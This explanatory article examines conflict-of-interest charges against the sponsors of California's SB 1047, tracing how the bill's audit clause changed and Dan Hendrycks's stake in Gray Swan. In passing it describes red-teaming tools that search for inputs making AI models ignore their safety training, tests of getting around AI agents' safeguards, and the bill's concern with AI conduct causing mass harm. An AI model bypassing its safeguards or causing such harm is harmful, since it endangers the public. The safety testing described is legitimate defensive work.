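# Conflict-of-interest allegations against the sponsors of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

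## The bill, its sponsors and what counts as a conflict of interest

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly, the online publication Pirate Wires alleged that Dan Hendrycks, one of the bill's most prominent supporters, could make money from it. Hendrycks was director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit whose lobbying arm had helped to draft the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Pirate Wires wrote that the two roles together "could be a significant conflict of interest". Hendrycks replied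 that Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits the bill required, and he gave up his stake in the company the same month.

Other critics pointed to the sponsors' donors. Goldman (2024) noted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that CAIS had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with ties to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement very concerned about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's backers.

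### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the form that reached the governor, applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. Luisa Rodriguez said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that no existing model met the test.

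The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the protocol. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a lightly supervised AI model that would be a crime if a human did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted.

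Before release, the developer had to assess the finished model and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to send the state Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, report any safety incident within 72 hours and, from 2026, have an outside firm carry out a yearly audit. The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers' identities, and laid plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

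People disagreed about how burdensome these requirements were. The staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called them "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million and developers already claimed to do similar risk assessments. Opponents told Goldman that the bill's language was vague and left developers afraid of liability for what customers did with their models.

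The bill went from introduction to veto in just under eight months. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* page lists its versions, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* page reproduces their official summaries.

- September 2023: Wiener files SB 294, an "intent bill" announcing that he means to legislate on AI safety.
- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- May 21: the Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- June 18: the Assembly's privacy committee takes it up.
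- July 2: Hendrycks testifies for it before the Judiciary Committee.
- July: Gray Swan announces its launch, and Pirate Wires publishes its charge within days.
- August 19 and 22: amendments remove, among other things, the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers.
- August 28 and 29: the Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16, and the Senate accepts the amended text, 30 to 9.
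- September 9: the bill goes to the governor.
- September 29: Newsom (2024) vetoes it, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

### Authors and sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is whoever brought the idea or the language to the legislator, and the legislator whose name is on the bill is its author, as the lobbyist Chris Micheli explains (Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). Congress calls that legislator the sponsor, so readers who know Congress are likely to misread the term. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines an author as the member who introduces a measure, and a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage".

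A sponsor can play a very large part in a bill. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers and lobbyists hustle to write hundreds of bills* (2019) reported that a lobbyist may write a proposed law from start to finish and then look for a legislator to introduce it. Using official bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, Kroeger's *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022) found that 40 percent of the bills introduced, and more than 60 percent of those that became law, listed an outside sponsor. Sponsored bills were still more likely to pass when Kroeger compared them with otherwise similar bills, though groups may simply be good at picking bills that were going to pass anyway. No state law requires legislators to name a bill's sponsor, but by strong custom they do, even when the sponsor is a tobacco company.

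So the fact that outside groups helped to write SB 1047 is no sign of anything improper. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three of them in its analysis:

- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS;
- Encode Justice, a youth movement concerned with AI;
- Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, a national group that campaigns on economic policy.

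CAIS was not a formal sponsor. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts but restricts lobbying. The Action Fund is a separate organization under section 501(c)(4), which allows far more lobbying but gives donors no deduction. In May 2024, Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described its origin on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in an episode titled *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*. He said CAIS had been getting inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and wanted an organization that could do more direct policy work, which he said a 501(c)(3) cannot do. That is a simplification, because the tax code lets a charity lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of its activities. Still, helping to write a major bill and campaigning for it over many months could strain that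 limit.

Calvin's accounts of the order of events differ slightly. He told Pirate Wires that the Action Fund was created after Wiener approached the group about co-sponsoring the bill, whereas on the podcast he had mentioned inquiries from several policymakers. Pirate Wires concluded in an editor's note that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. In August, Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener became interested in the subject through conversations in San Francisco, published the intent bill, and then contacted all three groups. In each version, Wiener made the first approach. That counts against the idea that CAIS went looking for a legislator to create a market, although the testimony comes mostly from one employee of one sponsor.

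Who controlled the text is more disputed. Pirate Wires wrote that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin answered on The Cognitive Revolution that the sponsors gave technical advice and suggested language, but Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. In August he added that some bill authors defer to staff and outside helpers, but that Wiener had been closely involved in the details.

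The bill's later history gives Calvin some support. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that removed a "limited duty exemption", which would have spared developers of less dangerous models most of the duties, and put the Frontier Model Division under a new board. In August further amendments removed the division. Calvin attributed that change partly to Anthropic, an AI developer that doubted California could run a new regulator well, and partly to the state's budget deficit. The sponsors did not have sole control of a text that committees and companies could alter this much. However, these changes do not show who wrote the first draft or who proposed any particular clause in it.

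### What a conflict of interest is

In professional and government ethics, a person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could improperly influence a judgment they owe to others, whether or not it does. A person can therefore have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong.

Whether an advocate has a conflict of interest depends largely on what duty the advocate owes. People aren't surprised when a solar company lobbies for solar subsidies, because they don't expect disinterested advice from it. Hendrycks spoke for the bill as the head of a research charity and as a technical expert, so listeners could reasonably take his views as a judgment about public safety. If there was a conflict, it was between that role and his stake in Gray Swan. He could not vote on the bill or add a clause to it.

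Arguments about conflicts of interest often confuse four claims that need different evidence: that someone has an interest, that they appear to have one, that it biased their judgment, and that their judgment is wrong. Suppose a home inspector who owns a third of a roofing company tells a buyer that the roof needs replacing. The company's ownership records are enough to prove the interest. If the inspector sold that share a month ago but the company's vans still have the inspector's name on them, the interest is gone, but a sensible buyer who sees a van will still be suspicious. This is what people mean by the appearance of a conflict. Showing that the share biased the inspection is much harder. One would want to know, for instance, whether this inspector condemns more roofs than colleagues who have no roofing company. Even an inspector with a stake and a bias can be right about the roof,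 and the way to find out is to have someone else inspect it.

For SB 1047, company records and Gray Swan's website can show that Hendrycks had an interest. Whether there was an appearance of conflict depends on what a reasonable observer knew in July 2024. To show bias, a critic would need evidence that the stake changed what Hendrycks or the Action Fund asked for, such as a clause they pressed for only after the company existed. The bill's merits as policy depend on its text and likely effects, not on who owned Gray Swan.

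### The California rules

California Government Code section 8920 forbids legislators, state officers and judges from having any interest, "financial or otherwise, direct or indirect", that substantially conflicts with the proper discharge of their public duties. This test is narrower than the ethical definition, since an interest that could sway someone may not be a substantial conflict.

More specific rules come from the Political Reform Act, which voters adopted in 1974. Section 87102.5 exposes legislators to the act's remedies if they take part in certain decisions in which they know, or have reason to know, that they have a financial interest. One such decision is introducing "nongeneral" legislation as lead author. Under section 87102.6, a bill is nongeneral if it will foreseeably have a direct and significant financial impact on identifiable people or properties, without a similar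 impact on the public. The rule would clearly apply to a senator who introduced a bill exempting only their own vineyard from a tax. Section 87105 sets a stricter procedure for certain other officials, who must state the interest publicly, recuse themselves, and leave the room until the discussion and vote are over. Section 87102.8 covers elected state officers deciding matters before their own agencies.

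All of these provisions apply to people who hold public office, and Hendrycks did not. Under these rules, a private citizen with a stake in a company may urge the Legislature to pass a bill that would help it, without having to sell the stake. The allegation against Hendrycks was therefore about ethics and candor. It concerned his finances, not Wiener's, which the rules for legislators would have covered.

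The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 would have barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, either on appointment or during their term. The nine-person board would have approved the rules for developers and auditors. The drafters therefore saw the danger of a regulator having a stake in the firms it regulates, but the rule would have applied only to future board members, not to people who worked on the bill.

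Outside sponsors instead come under the lobbying provisions of the Political Reform Act, which require disclosure. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that interprets the act, says disclosure is meant to let the public see who makes and who receives payments to influence legislation, including the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill (*Lobbying Manual*, 2019). An organization that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm files a quarterly report, Form 635, naming the bills it tried to influence and what it paid to do so. According to the FPPC, the report leaves out bills the organization was only monitoring. An attachment itemizes other spending, such as the cost of urging the public to contact legislators, which the FPPC counts as a payment to influence legislation. Under the California Secretary of State's filing rules, a group with no lobbyist must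 still file if it spends $5,000 or more.

These reports can show that an organization lobbied for SB 1047 and how much it spent. They would not ordinarily disclose a director's shares in a private company, because those shares are not a lobbying payment. Journalists and opponents had to learn of Hendrycks's role at Gray Swan from the company's announcement and website.

The letters that groups send legislators for or against a bill are public records, but CalMatters (2026) reported that seasoned Capitol insiders struggle to get them and that its own journalists had sought better access for more than a year. In February 2026 two Assembly members introduced a bill that would require the Legislature to post the letters online. One of them was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the privacy committee when it considered SB 1047.

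## How mandatory audits entered the bill and how the clause changed

The charge against Hendrycks concerned the bill's audits, because a law that makes developers buy audits creates customers for the firms that sell them. In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 largely let developers decide whether to hire an outside auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made outside audits mandatory in June. Later amendments changed the form of the audit and made it start two years earlier.

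### Outside checks before June 2024

The April 16 text of SB 1047 required a developer to ensure that its staff followed its safety and security protocol. One required step was "conducting audits, including through third parties as appropriate". The text set no schedule for these audits and did not define when a third-party audit was appropriate.

The same text provided for an "optional accreditation process" in which the Frontier Model Division could accredit outside firms for three years at a time. An accredited firm could then certify that a developer followed the division's standards and best practices, but no developer needed a certificate. The division also had to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act, taking into account how far a developer had complied with its own protocol. A certificate from a state-accredited firm would have been useful evidence of that compliance,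 so even the optional scheme could have created some demand for auditors.

The April text gave outside testers a firmer role than outside auditors. The protocol had to explain how the developer's testing covered fine-tuning and other modifications "performed by third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities", meaning the model's hazardous capabilities. This resembles red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. The committee rewrote the passage in June, and the final version of it does not mention outside experts.

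Gray Swan's business is closer to red-teaming than to checking a company's compliance records, so the testing duty would have been more useful to it than the audit duty. But the testing duty got weaker as the bill progressed, while the audit duty got stronger. This counts against the theory that the sponsors were building a market for Gray Swan, though it doesn't refute it, since they may have wanted to keep the testing language and failed.

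### The committee's amendments of June 18

For the June 18 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the then-current June 5 version of the bill with the committee's proposed amendments. They noted that accreditation was still "optional" in that version. The amendments, they wrote, would keep the accreditation scheme but "make third party auditing mandatory".

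The proposed text would have required developers, from January 1, 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before putting a covered model to commercial or public use. They would also have had to include a certificate in their annual filing with the Frontier Model Division. An auditor who refused to certify could have held up the release of a model that had cost more than $100 million in computing power alone.

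Under the committee's text, an accredited firm would also have certified that a developer met the requirements of the act itself, rather than the division's best practices, as in the April version.

The committee also deleted the words "as appropriate" from the older audit language, so that carrying out the protocol would include audits by outside firms. That passage had no 2028 start date. Elsewhere in the analysis, the staff wrote that third-party audits would begin in 2028, so they probably didn't intend to require them earlier, but a court could have read the draft either way.

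The staff argued for several of the other amendments in some detail, but they described the audit mandate in three sentences and gave no reason for it. The most likely reason, though this is an inference, is that the committee wanted someone other than the developer to check compliance. When it added the mandate, the committee also abolished the limited duty exemption, which the staff said had allowed developers "to self-certify that their models possess no harmful capabilities". The staff's analysis opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that these companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

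The committee's amendments let the Frontier Model Division accredit auditors and adjust the computing thresholds for covered models. The staff wrote that with these powers the division could determine both which companies the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. They proposed a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the division, with one seat each for academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, whose members release their models for anyone to download. The committee hoped that this mix would keep the division's work "fair and free of bias".

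At the hearing, Wiener accepted the amendments outlined in the analysis and thanked Bauer-Kahan and her staff for "working very intensively on this bill," according to the transcript published by CalMatters. He had also agreed to keep working with the committee on six matters, including enforcement, whistleblower protections and the structure of the new board. Audits were not among them, which suggests that he did not strongly object to the mandate.

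### The July and August versions

LegiScan lists four more versions between that hearing and the final votes, dated June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22. The July 3 version appeared the day after Hendrycks testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee.

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the July text's audit rules, which the August amendments replaced. Developers had to send their audit reports to the Frontier Model Division, which issued guidance that auditors did not have to follow. Under the committee's June 18 plan, by contrast, the audit ended in a certificate. Calvin doesn't mention accreditation, so the drafters may already have dropped it by July.

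The August amendments removed the division from the bill and gave the existing Government Operations Agency the job of regulating auditors through binding rules. With no division to receive the audit reports, developers would have had to publish them, with redactions, and send them to the Attorney General. Calvin wrote that the audits would also help ensure that companies used redactions properly.

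The final text has no accreditation scheme. Any third-party auditor could have done the work if it followed best practices and any state rules once they were issued. This would have made it easier for a new company to enter the market. But the auditor could no longer block a release. It would have written a yearly report on the developer's compliance, and the Attorney General would have decided whether to sue over any failure.

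The amendments also introduced penalties for auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations. The California Legislature's final text set them at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. An auditor could owe a civil penalty for a false report even if it harmed nobody, whereas a developer that broke the safety rules risked one only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which covers the August text, the agency could also issue binding regulations for audits, but only voluntary safety guidance for developers.

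The committee had proposed that audits start in 2028, but this date also changed. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows that both the August 22 text and the one sent to the governor require annual audits from January 1, 2026. Wiener had accepted the committee's amendments two days before the June 20 version, so the new date most likely first appeared in one of the three versions after that. Calvin's overview covers details as minor as whistleblowing programs for contractors, but it does not mention or explain a new start date for audits.

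Dropping the accreditation requirement may explain the change. Under the June version, the state would have had to create a new division, write accreditation standards and approve some auditors before any developer could obtain a certificate, and the 2028 date allowed time for that. Once developers could hire an auditor the state had not approved, there was less reason to wait.

Which version moved the date matters to the charge because an earlier start would have brought the first audit fees two years closer. Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan in July, after the July 3 version and before both August versions. He still had shares that could gain from the change if it was made on July 3, but not if it was made in August. A July 3 change would not by itself show that he or the Action Fund had asked for it.

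Audits would have had few buyers at first. The committee's staff estimated in June that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed for the bill to cover them. More developers would have needed audits as they trained larger models, but for some years auditing firms would have competed for the business of a handful of very large companies.

### Auditing a developer and testing a model

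Section 22603(e) of the bill's final text required each developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". Section 22603 contained nearly all of a developer's safety duties, from cybersecurity to incident reports. The bill gave the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report had to assess in detail what the developer had done to comply and, if the auditor found failures, identify them and recommend improvements.

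The report also had to include an assessment of the developer's internal controls, the arrangements a company uses to make sure its staff follow the rules. The bill mentioned the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance. An auditor would therefore have needed to check whether those people had the power to stop a release or only the job title.

The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. The developer could hire a red-teaming company to help, but did not have to. The bill did not require the auditor to test the model.

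A developer might promise in its protocol that biologists will spend four weeks trying to get a new model to help them make a pathogen, and that a named executive will then decide whether the model is safe to release. A red-teaming company could supply the biologists and would report what the model did. The auditor would later check whether the four weeks of testing took place, whether the records were good enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and whether the executive saw the results before deciding. Red-teaming takes expertise in attacking models, while much of the audit is ordinary work for an auditing firm. Hendrycks relied on this difference in July when he compared the bill's audits to those of the accounting firm PwC.

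The two jobs differ, but the final text did not separate them completely. Section 22603 also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor checking compliance with that rule would have needed some idea of how dangerous the model was, which is hard to get without understanding the tests. A cautious auditor might have rerun a few of them, using the records the developer had to keep, or paid a specialist to do it. A company skilled in AI security could therefore plausibly have been an auditor or a subcontractor to one. The amount of this work would have depended on regulations that nobody had yet written.

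Even without the audit clause, the bill could also have benefited every company that sold red-teaming services. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and a court deciding whether they had done so could have considered how rigorously they investigated the risks. Hiring an outside company to red-team a model would have been one way to show rigor.

### Rules on auditors' and regulators' independence

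The final text required an "independent" audit by a "third-party" auditor but defined neither word. It left the details to the Government Operations Agency, which had to issue binding regulations to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. At a minimum, these regulations had to be consistent with guidance from two federal bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI Safety Institute.

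The agency had until January 1, 2027 to issue the regulations, a year after the audits were due to begin. Unless the agency issued them early, the first auditors would have had only the general requirement of independence and "best practices for auditors" to go by. Each developer would have chosen its own auditor. The bill had no specific rule against hiring a firm that also sold the developer other services or that the developer partly owned, although a court might well have decided that such a firm was not independent. The bill also did not restrict auditing firms whose owners had campaigned for it.

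Two cross-references in the audit provisions are wrong, possibly because the drafters were in a hurry. The audit clause directs auditors to follow regulations under subdivision (d) of another section, but that subdivision deals with computing thresholds, and the audit regulations are in subdivision (e). The penalty clause singles out paragraph (6) of the audit clause, which is about publishing the report, instead of paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentation. An auditor who lied would still have been liable, because the penalty clause also covered intentional or reckless violations of the other paragraphs.

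The rules for the Board of Frontier Models were much more specific. Besides having no financial interest in an entity the board regulated, members had to be free of outside influence, take no instructions from anyone and avoid any occupation incompatible with their duties. They could serve at most eight years. By then the board also had a seat for an expert in AI safety.

The ban on financial interests would probably have covered stakes in auditing firms as well as in AI developers. The bill was not explicit about this, but the board would have approved binding audit regulations, and auditors who broke them intentionally or recklessly could have faced penalties. If so, an AI safety researcher who owned part of an auditing firm could not have joined the board without giving up the stake.

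The committee's June 18 draft had no such rule and relied on the mix of appointments to keep the board fair. The California Legislature's August 22 text shows both old and new numbering in its list of board members, which suggests that the drafters added the rule in that round of changes. If so, they added it about a month after the charge against Hendrycks became public. The charge may have prompted the rule, but bans on regulators owning shares in the companies they regulate are common enough to need no explanation.

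### Who asked for the mandate

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described mandatory auditing as its own amendment. This is the best evidence of where the mandate came from, and it counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the Action Fund wrote a guaranteed market for audits into its own bill. Committee staff also quoted letters of support from two of the sponsors, the Action Fund and Encode Justice. In the quoted passages, the two groups argue for safeguards in general and do not mention audits.

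But the committee could have adopted a change that someone else suggested, and the sponsors were in contact with its staff. The staff explained the purpose of an exemption for harms that people could easily cause without an advanced model "according to the author and sponsors". If the sponsors were discussing the wording of that clause with the committee, they could have discussed the audit clause too. The bill they had helped to draft also provided for outside audits and accredited auditors before the committee made audits compulsory.

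By August the Action Fund supported the clause. Calvin presented the binding rules for auditors and the penalties for misrepresentation as improvements. He attributed the August amendments as a whole to conversations with people from industry, universities and the open-source community, but did not say who had wanted the audit changes or where the June mandate had come from.

The committee's later record makes it easier to believe that it came up with the 2024 audit requirement itself, without a sponsor suggesting it. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that in July 2025 it added mandatory third-party audits to another AI safety bill, SB 53. Bauer-Kahan, who still chaired the committee, also wrote a bill that would make AI auditors enroll with the state, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

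The most useful evidence would be the sponsors' correspondence with the committee between June 5, when accreditation was still optional, and June 18. Even if the sponsors asked for mandatory audits, that would not prove much about their motive, because an advocate who distrusts AI companies' reports about themselves has good reason to want an outside auditor, whether or not a colleague owns a company that might do the work. A request for something that only a company like Gray Swan could supply would be much more damaging, but the audit clause in the final text did not require anything so specific.

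## Gray Swan's launch and the charge against Hendrycks, July 2024

Gray Swan announced its public launch on Tuesday, July 16, 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Until then it had operated without publicity. By Wednesday Hendrycks was answering people on X who suggested that he had a conflict of interest. By Friday Pirate Wires had published the charge at length.

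### The company at its launch

Hendrycks founded Gray Swan with computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, including Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter. Its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". The company launched with two products. Shade was a red-teaming tool that automatically searched for inputs that would make a customer's AI model ignore its safety training. Cygnet was a language model that Gray Swan had trained to withstand such inputs. Later that month, Gray Swan (2024) said it wanted to make products useful to AI developers of all sizes, a much wider market than the few companies SB 1047 would have covered.

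Neither the company's statement nor the Pirate Wires article gives a founding date, but a British government contract helps narrow it down. Contracts Finder (2024), the UK's public register of government contracts, lists an award to "Grey Swan Security Inc" of Wilmington, Delaware, almost certainly the same company under a misspelled name. Bids closed on May 7, 2024, and work began on June 28. If the company bid by the deadline, it existed at least six weeks before the Assembly's privacy committee proposed mandatory outside audits, so its founders didn't set it up in response to that proposal. They may still have known about the bill, which Wiener had introduced in February.

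The value of the British work is uncertain. Pirate Wires put it at about £129,000, while Contracts Finder lists £440,000. The descriptions are similar enough that they probably refer to the same project, but Contracts Finder did not publish its notice until August 8, so Pirate Wires must have used another record. There may have been two contracts, or one whose value changed. The notice also has at least one mistake, because it dates the award to August 28, nearly three weeks after the notice was published.

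According to the notice, Gray Swan was to build "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve something hidden in it. Some would simulate a cyberattack from beginning to end. It was also to build tests of how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards on AI agents, meaning language models that can use outside software.

This contract gives the charge some support. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against several harms, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and Gray Swan was already testing whether models could help carry out such attacks. But the British government bought these tests although no law like SB 1047 required them, so the company had a business whether or not the bill passed.

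### The Pirate Wires article

Gorrell (2024) presented the conflict as a fact in the headline, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, but wrote in the text only that there could be one. One copy of the article is dated June 19, 2024, which must be wrong, because Gorrell discusses Hendrycks's testimony of July 2. Another copy, from Pirate Wires (2024), is dated July 19, which fits the events.

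Gorrell's argument is a chain of claims:

- CAIS's lobbying arm, the Action Fund, wrote SB 1047 in all but name, and Hendrycks appears to have been deeply involved.
- The bill would create a market for products and services that help developers comply with it.
- Gray Swan's products could meet some of that demand.
- Hendrycks could therefore make money from the bill, and could also gain power over the AI industry by setting its safety standards and controlling how they were enforced.

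Gorrell added that customers and regulators might prefer Gray Swan because its co-founder had helped to draft the law. This advantage is plausible, and a rival with an equally good product would lack it. Gorrell also suggested that the British contract left the company well placed to sponsor similar legislation in the UK. That was speculation, and the article contains no evidence that Gray Swan intended to.

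Pirate Wires later added two editor's notes. The first corrected a statement that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate third-party auditors. That was roughly true of the committee's June draft, which had the division accredit auditors, so the correction is further evidence that the drafters had dropped accreditation by July. The second note set out the order in which Wiener, CAIS and the Action Fund came together, after Calvin disputed the article's account.

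The correction also weakened the claim about power. If a state office chose who could audit, a company on good terms with that office might have gained some control over enforcement. Once the bill no longer gave the office that choice, it was much harder to see how Gray Swan would gain such control. Pirate Wires still kept the sentence saying that Hendrycks could end up "controlling the mechanism by which those standards are enforced".

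### The publication's own ties and other critics

Pirate Wires also had ties to venture capital, and venture investors in AI had an interest in how California regulated it. The newsletter's founder, Mike Solana, is chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm where Peter Thiel is a partner. Founders Fund and Thiel have funded the newsletter, though Solana says it is independent.

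About two weeks before Gorrell's article, Solana (2024), in *We Are the Media Now*, urged people in the technology industry to give their scoops to a "value-aligned company" such as Pirate Wires. Solana also mentioned a round of financing 18 months earlier, without naming the investors, and argued that "the more we share our biases, the more our readers trust us". Gorrell's article on Gray Swan doesn't mention Founders Fund. A reader who wanted to know about Hendrycks's shares could reasonably have wanted to know about Founders Fund too. However, anyone could check Hendrycks's title on Gray Swan's website and his posts on X, regardless of who paid for the article.

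Other people made the charge too, starting with those Hendrycks answered on X before the article appeared. In November, Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that unnamed critics had accused Hendrycks of a conflict because the bill would make companies "use auditing tools". By then the charge had become simpler and less accurate. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and hire an auditor, but not to buy anyone's tools.

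The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against SB 1047. In August 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, explained what he thought was behind the bill in an interview on Sriram Krishnan's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. Krishnan, who worked with Casado, also opposed the bill. When Krishnan's co-host asked who was funding it, Casado called it "the classic Baptist and Bootleggers". The phrase comes from the economics of regulation. Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it removes their legal competition.

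Casado put CAIS with the "Baptists," who support regulation out of conviction, though Hendrycks would have been a convenient example of a "bootlegger," who supports it out of self-interest. "I think they really believe," Casado said of the people concerned about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Hendrycks a great AI researcher. He named Wiener as the bootlegger instead. He didn't mention Gray Swan in that answer, possibly because Hendrycks had given up his stake about a month earlier.

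Casado also said in the interview that "a state entity" would audit the largest models, but under the bill private firms would have done it. The charge against Hendrycks depends on private firms doing the work, because they would have earned no audit fees if the state had done the audits.

### Hendrycks's replies

In posts on X quoted by Pirate Wires, Hendrycks wrote that the bill's audits were "more PWC type audits", referring to the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Such an audit checks "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", whereas a different kind might address "was your testing good enough?" In another post, he wrote that offering the audits the bill required was "not the intention or the plan for Gray Swan AI". He said that as an advisor he was not involved in any such effort there or any other effort to offer audits relevant to SB 1047.

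His description of the audits was largely correct, since an auditor would mostly have checked records and procedures.

Gorrell called the replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst" and objected to their wording. Hendrycks had called himself an advisor, although the website called him a co-founder, and had denied a plan to sell audits without ruling them out. Gorrell also found it odd that someone would deny involvement in efforts that supposedly didn't exist.

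The objection about his title is fair. Hendrycks's title included "advisor", but "co-founder" matters more here. An outside advisor may have no shares, whereas a co-founder usually has many, and shares pay off whether or not the owner works on a particular product. His statement that he had no part in any auditing work therefore didn't address his financial interest. The other two objections are weaker. People commonly speak of a young company's plans because nobody knows what it will sell in three years, and Hendrycks could have denied both the effort and his part in it to be thorough. Gray Swan itself soon made the broader promise, saying on July 25 that it would not become an auditing company.

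Gorrell's best answer was that a firm like PwC would work from data that "would first need to be collected by a tool like Shade". Gray Swan could therefore stay out of auditing and still sell developers the tests that the auditors later examined. Hendrycks did not address this possibility in his posts.

### Selling audits and selling tests

The charge therefore covers two possible kinds of gain. Gray Swan would have gained directly from the audit clause if it had sold audits, and indirectly if it had sold tests to developers who had to show that they had tested their models.

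There is little evidence of a direct gain. Gray Swan had no auditing product, Hendrycks said it wasn't planning one, and the bill's auditors would mostly have done work unlike what Shade did. The first audits were also not due until January 1, 2028, nearly three and a half years after the launch, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), published on August 19. The California Legislature's final text has audits starting in 2026, so the drafters most likely moved the date in late August, after Hendrycks had given up his stake, and not on July 3, when he still held it.

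An indirect gain is much more plausible, because the bill required developers to test their models. The June draft of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have made them name "specific tests" in their protocols, review those protocols every year and put reasonable safeguards in place. Shade could have supplied some of these tests, and the methods behind Cygnet might have helped with the safeguards.

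Suppose a developer commits in its protocol to running 10,000 automated attacks on a new model and fixing any weakness that could help someone make a weapon. It pays Gray Swan to run the attacks and keeps the results. A year later, an accounting firm checks that the attacks took place and that the developer fixed the weaknesses they exposed. Hendrycks's comparison with PwC is accurate here, and Gray Swan earns nothing from the audit. But Gray Swan still makes money from the tests, and the prospect of an audit gave the developer a reason to buy tests with good records.

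A testing company would also have lost very little by promising not to sell audits, because an auditor that had sold a developer its tests would be checking its own work. US law prohibits accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit for much the same reason. SB 1047 had no rule that specific, but a company that expected to earn more from tests than from audits would still have had good reason to stay out of auditing.

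Gorrell went too far, though, in writing that an auditor's data would have to come from a tool like Shade. Developers could have built their own tools or bought a competitor's. The large AI companies already employed people to attack their own models, and the bill would have let them keep doing so. Gorrell's argument supports the narrower claim that the bill could have increased Gray Swan's sales, by an amount that depended on choices developers hadn't yet made.

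Hendrycks campaigned for SB 1047, but the evidence that he helped write it is weaker. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill, Hendrycks posted a detailed defense of it, with a link to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. He also testified for it. This shows that he knew the bill well, but not that he wrote any of it. In November Goldman credited him with "a big role in drafting" the bill, without saying which parts. Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that CAIS had provided "some much-needed technical expertise".

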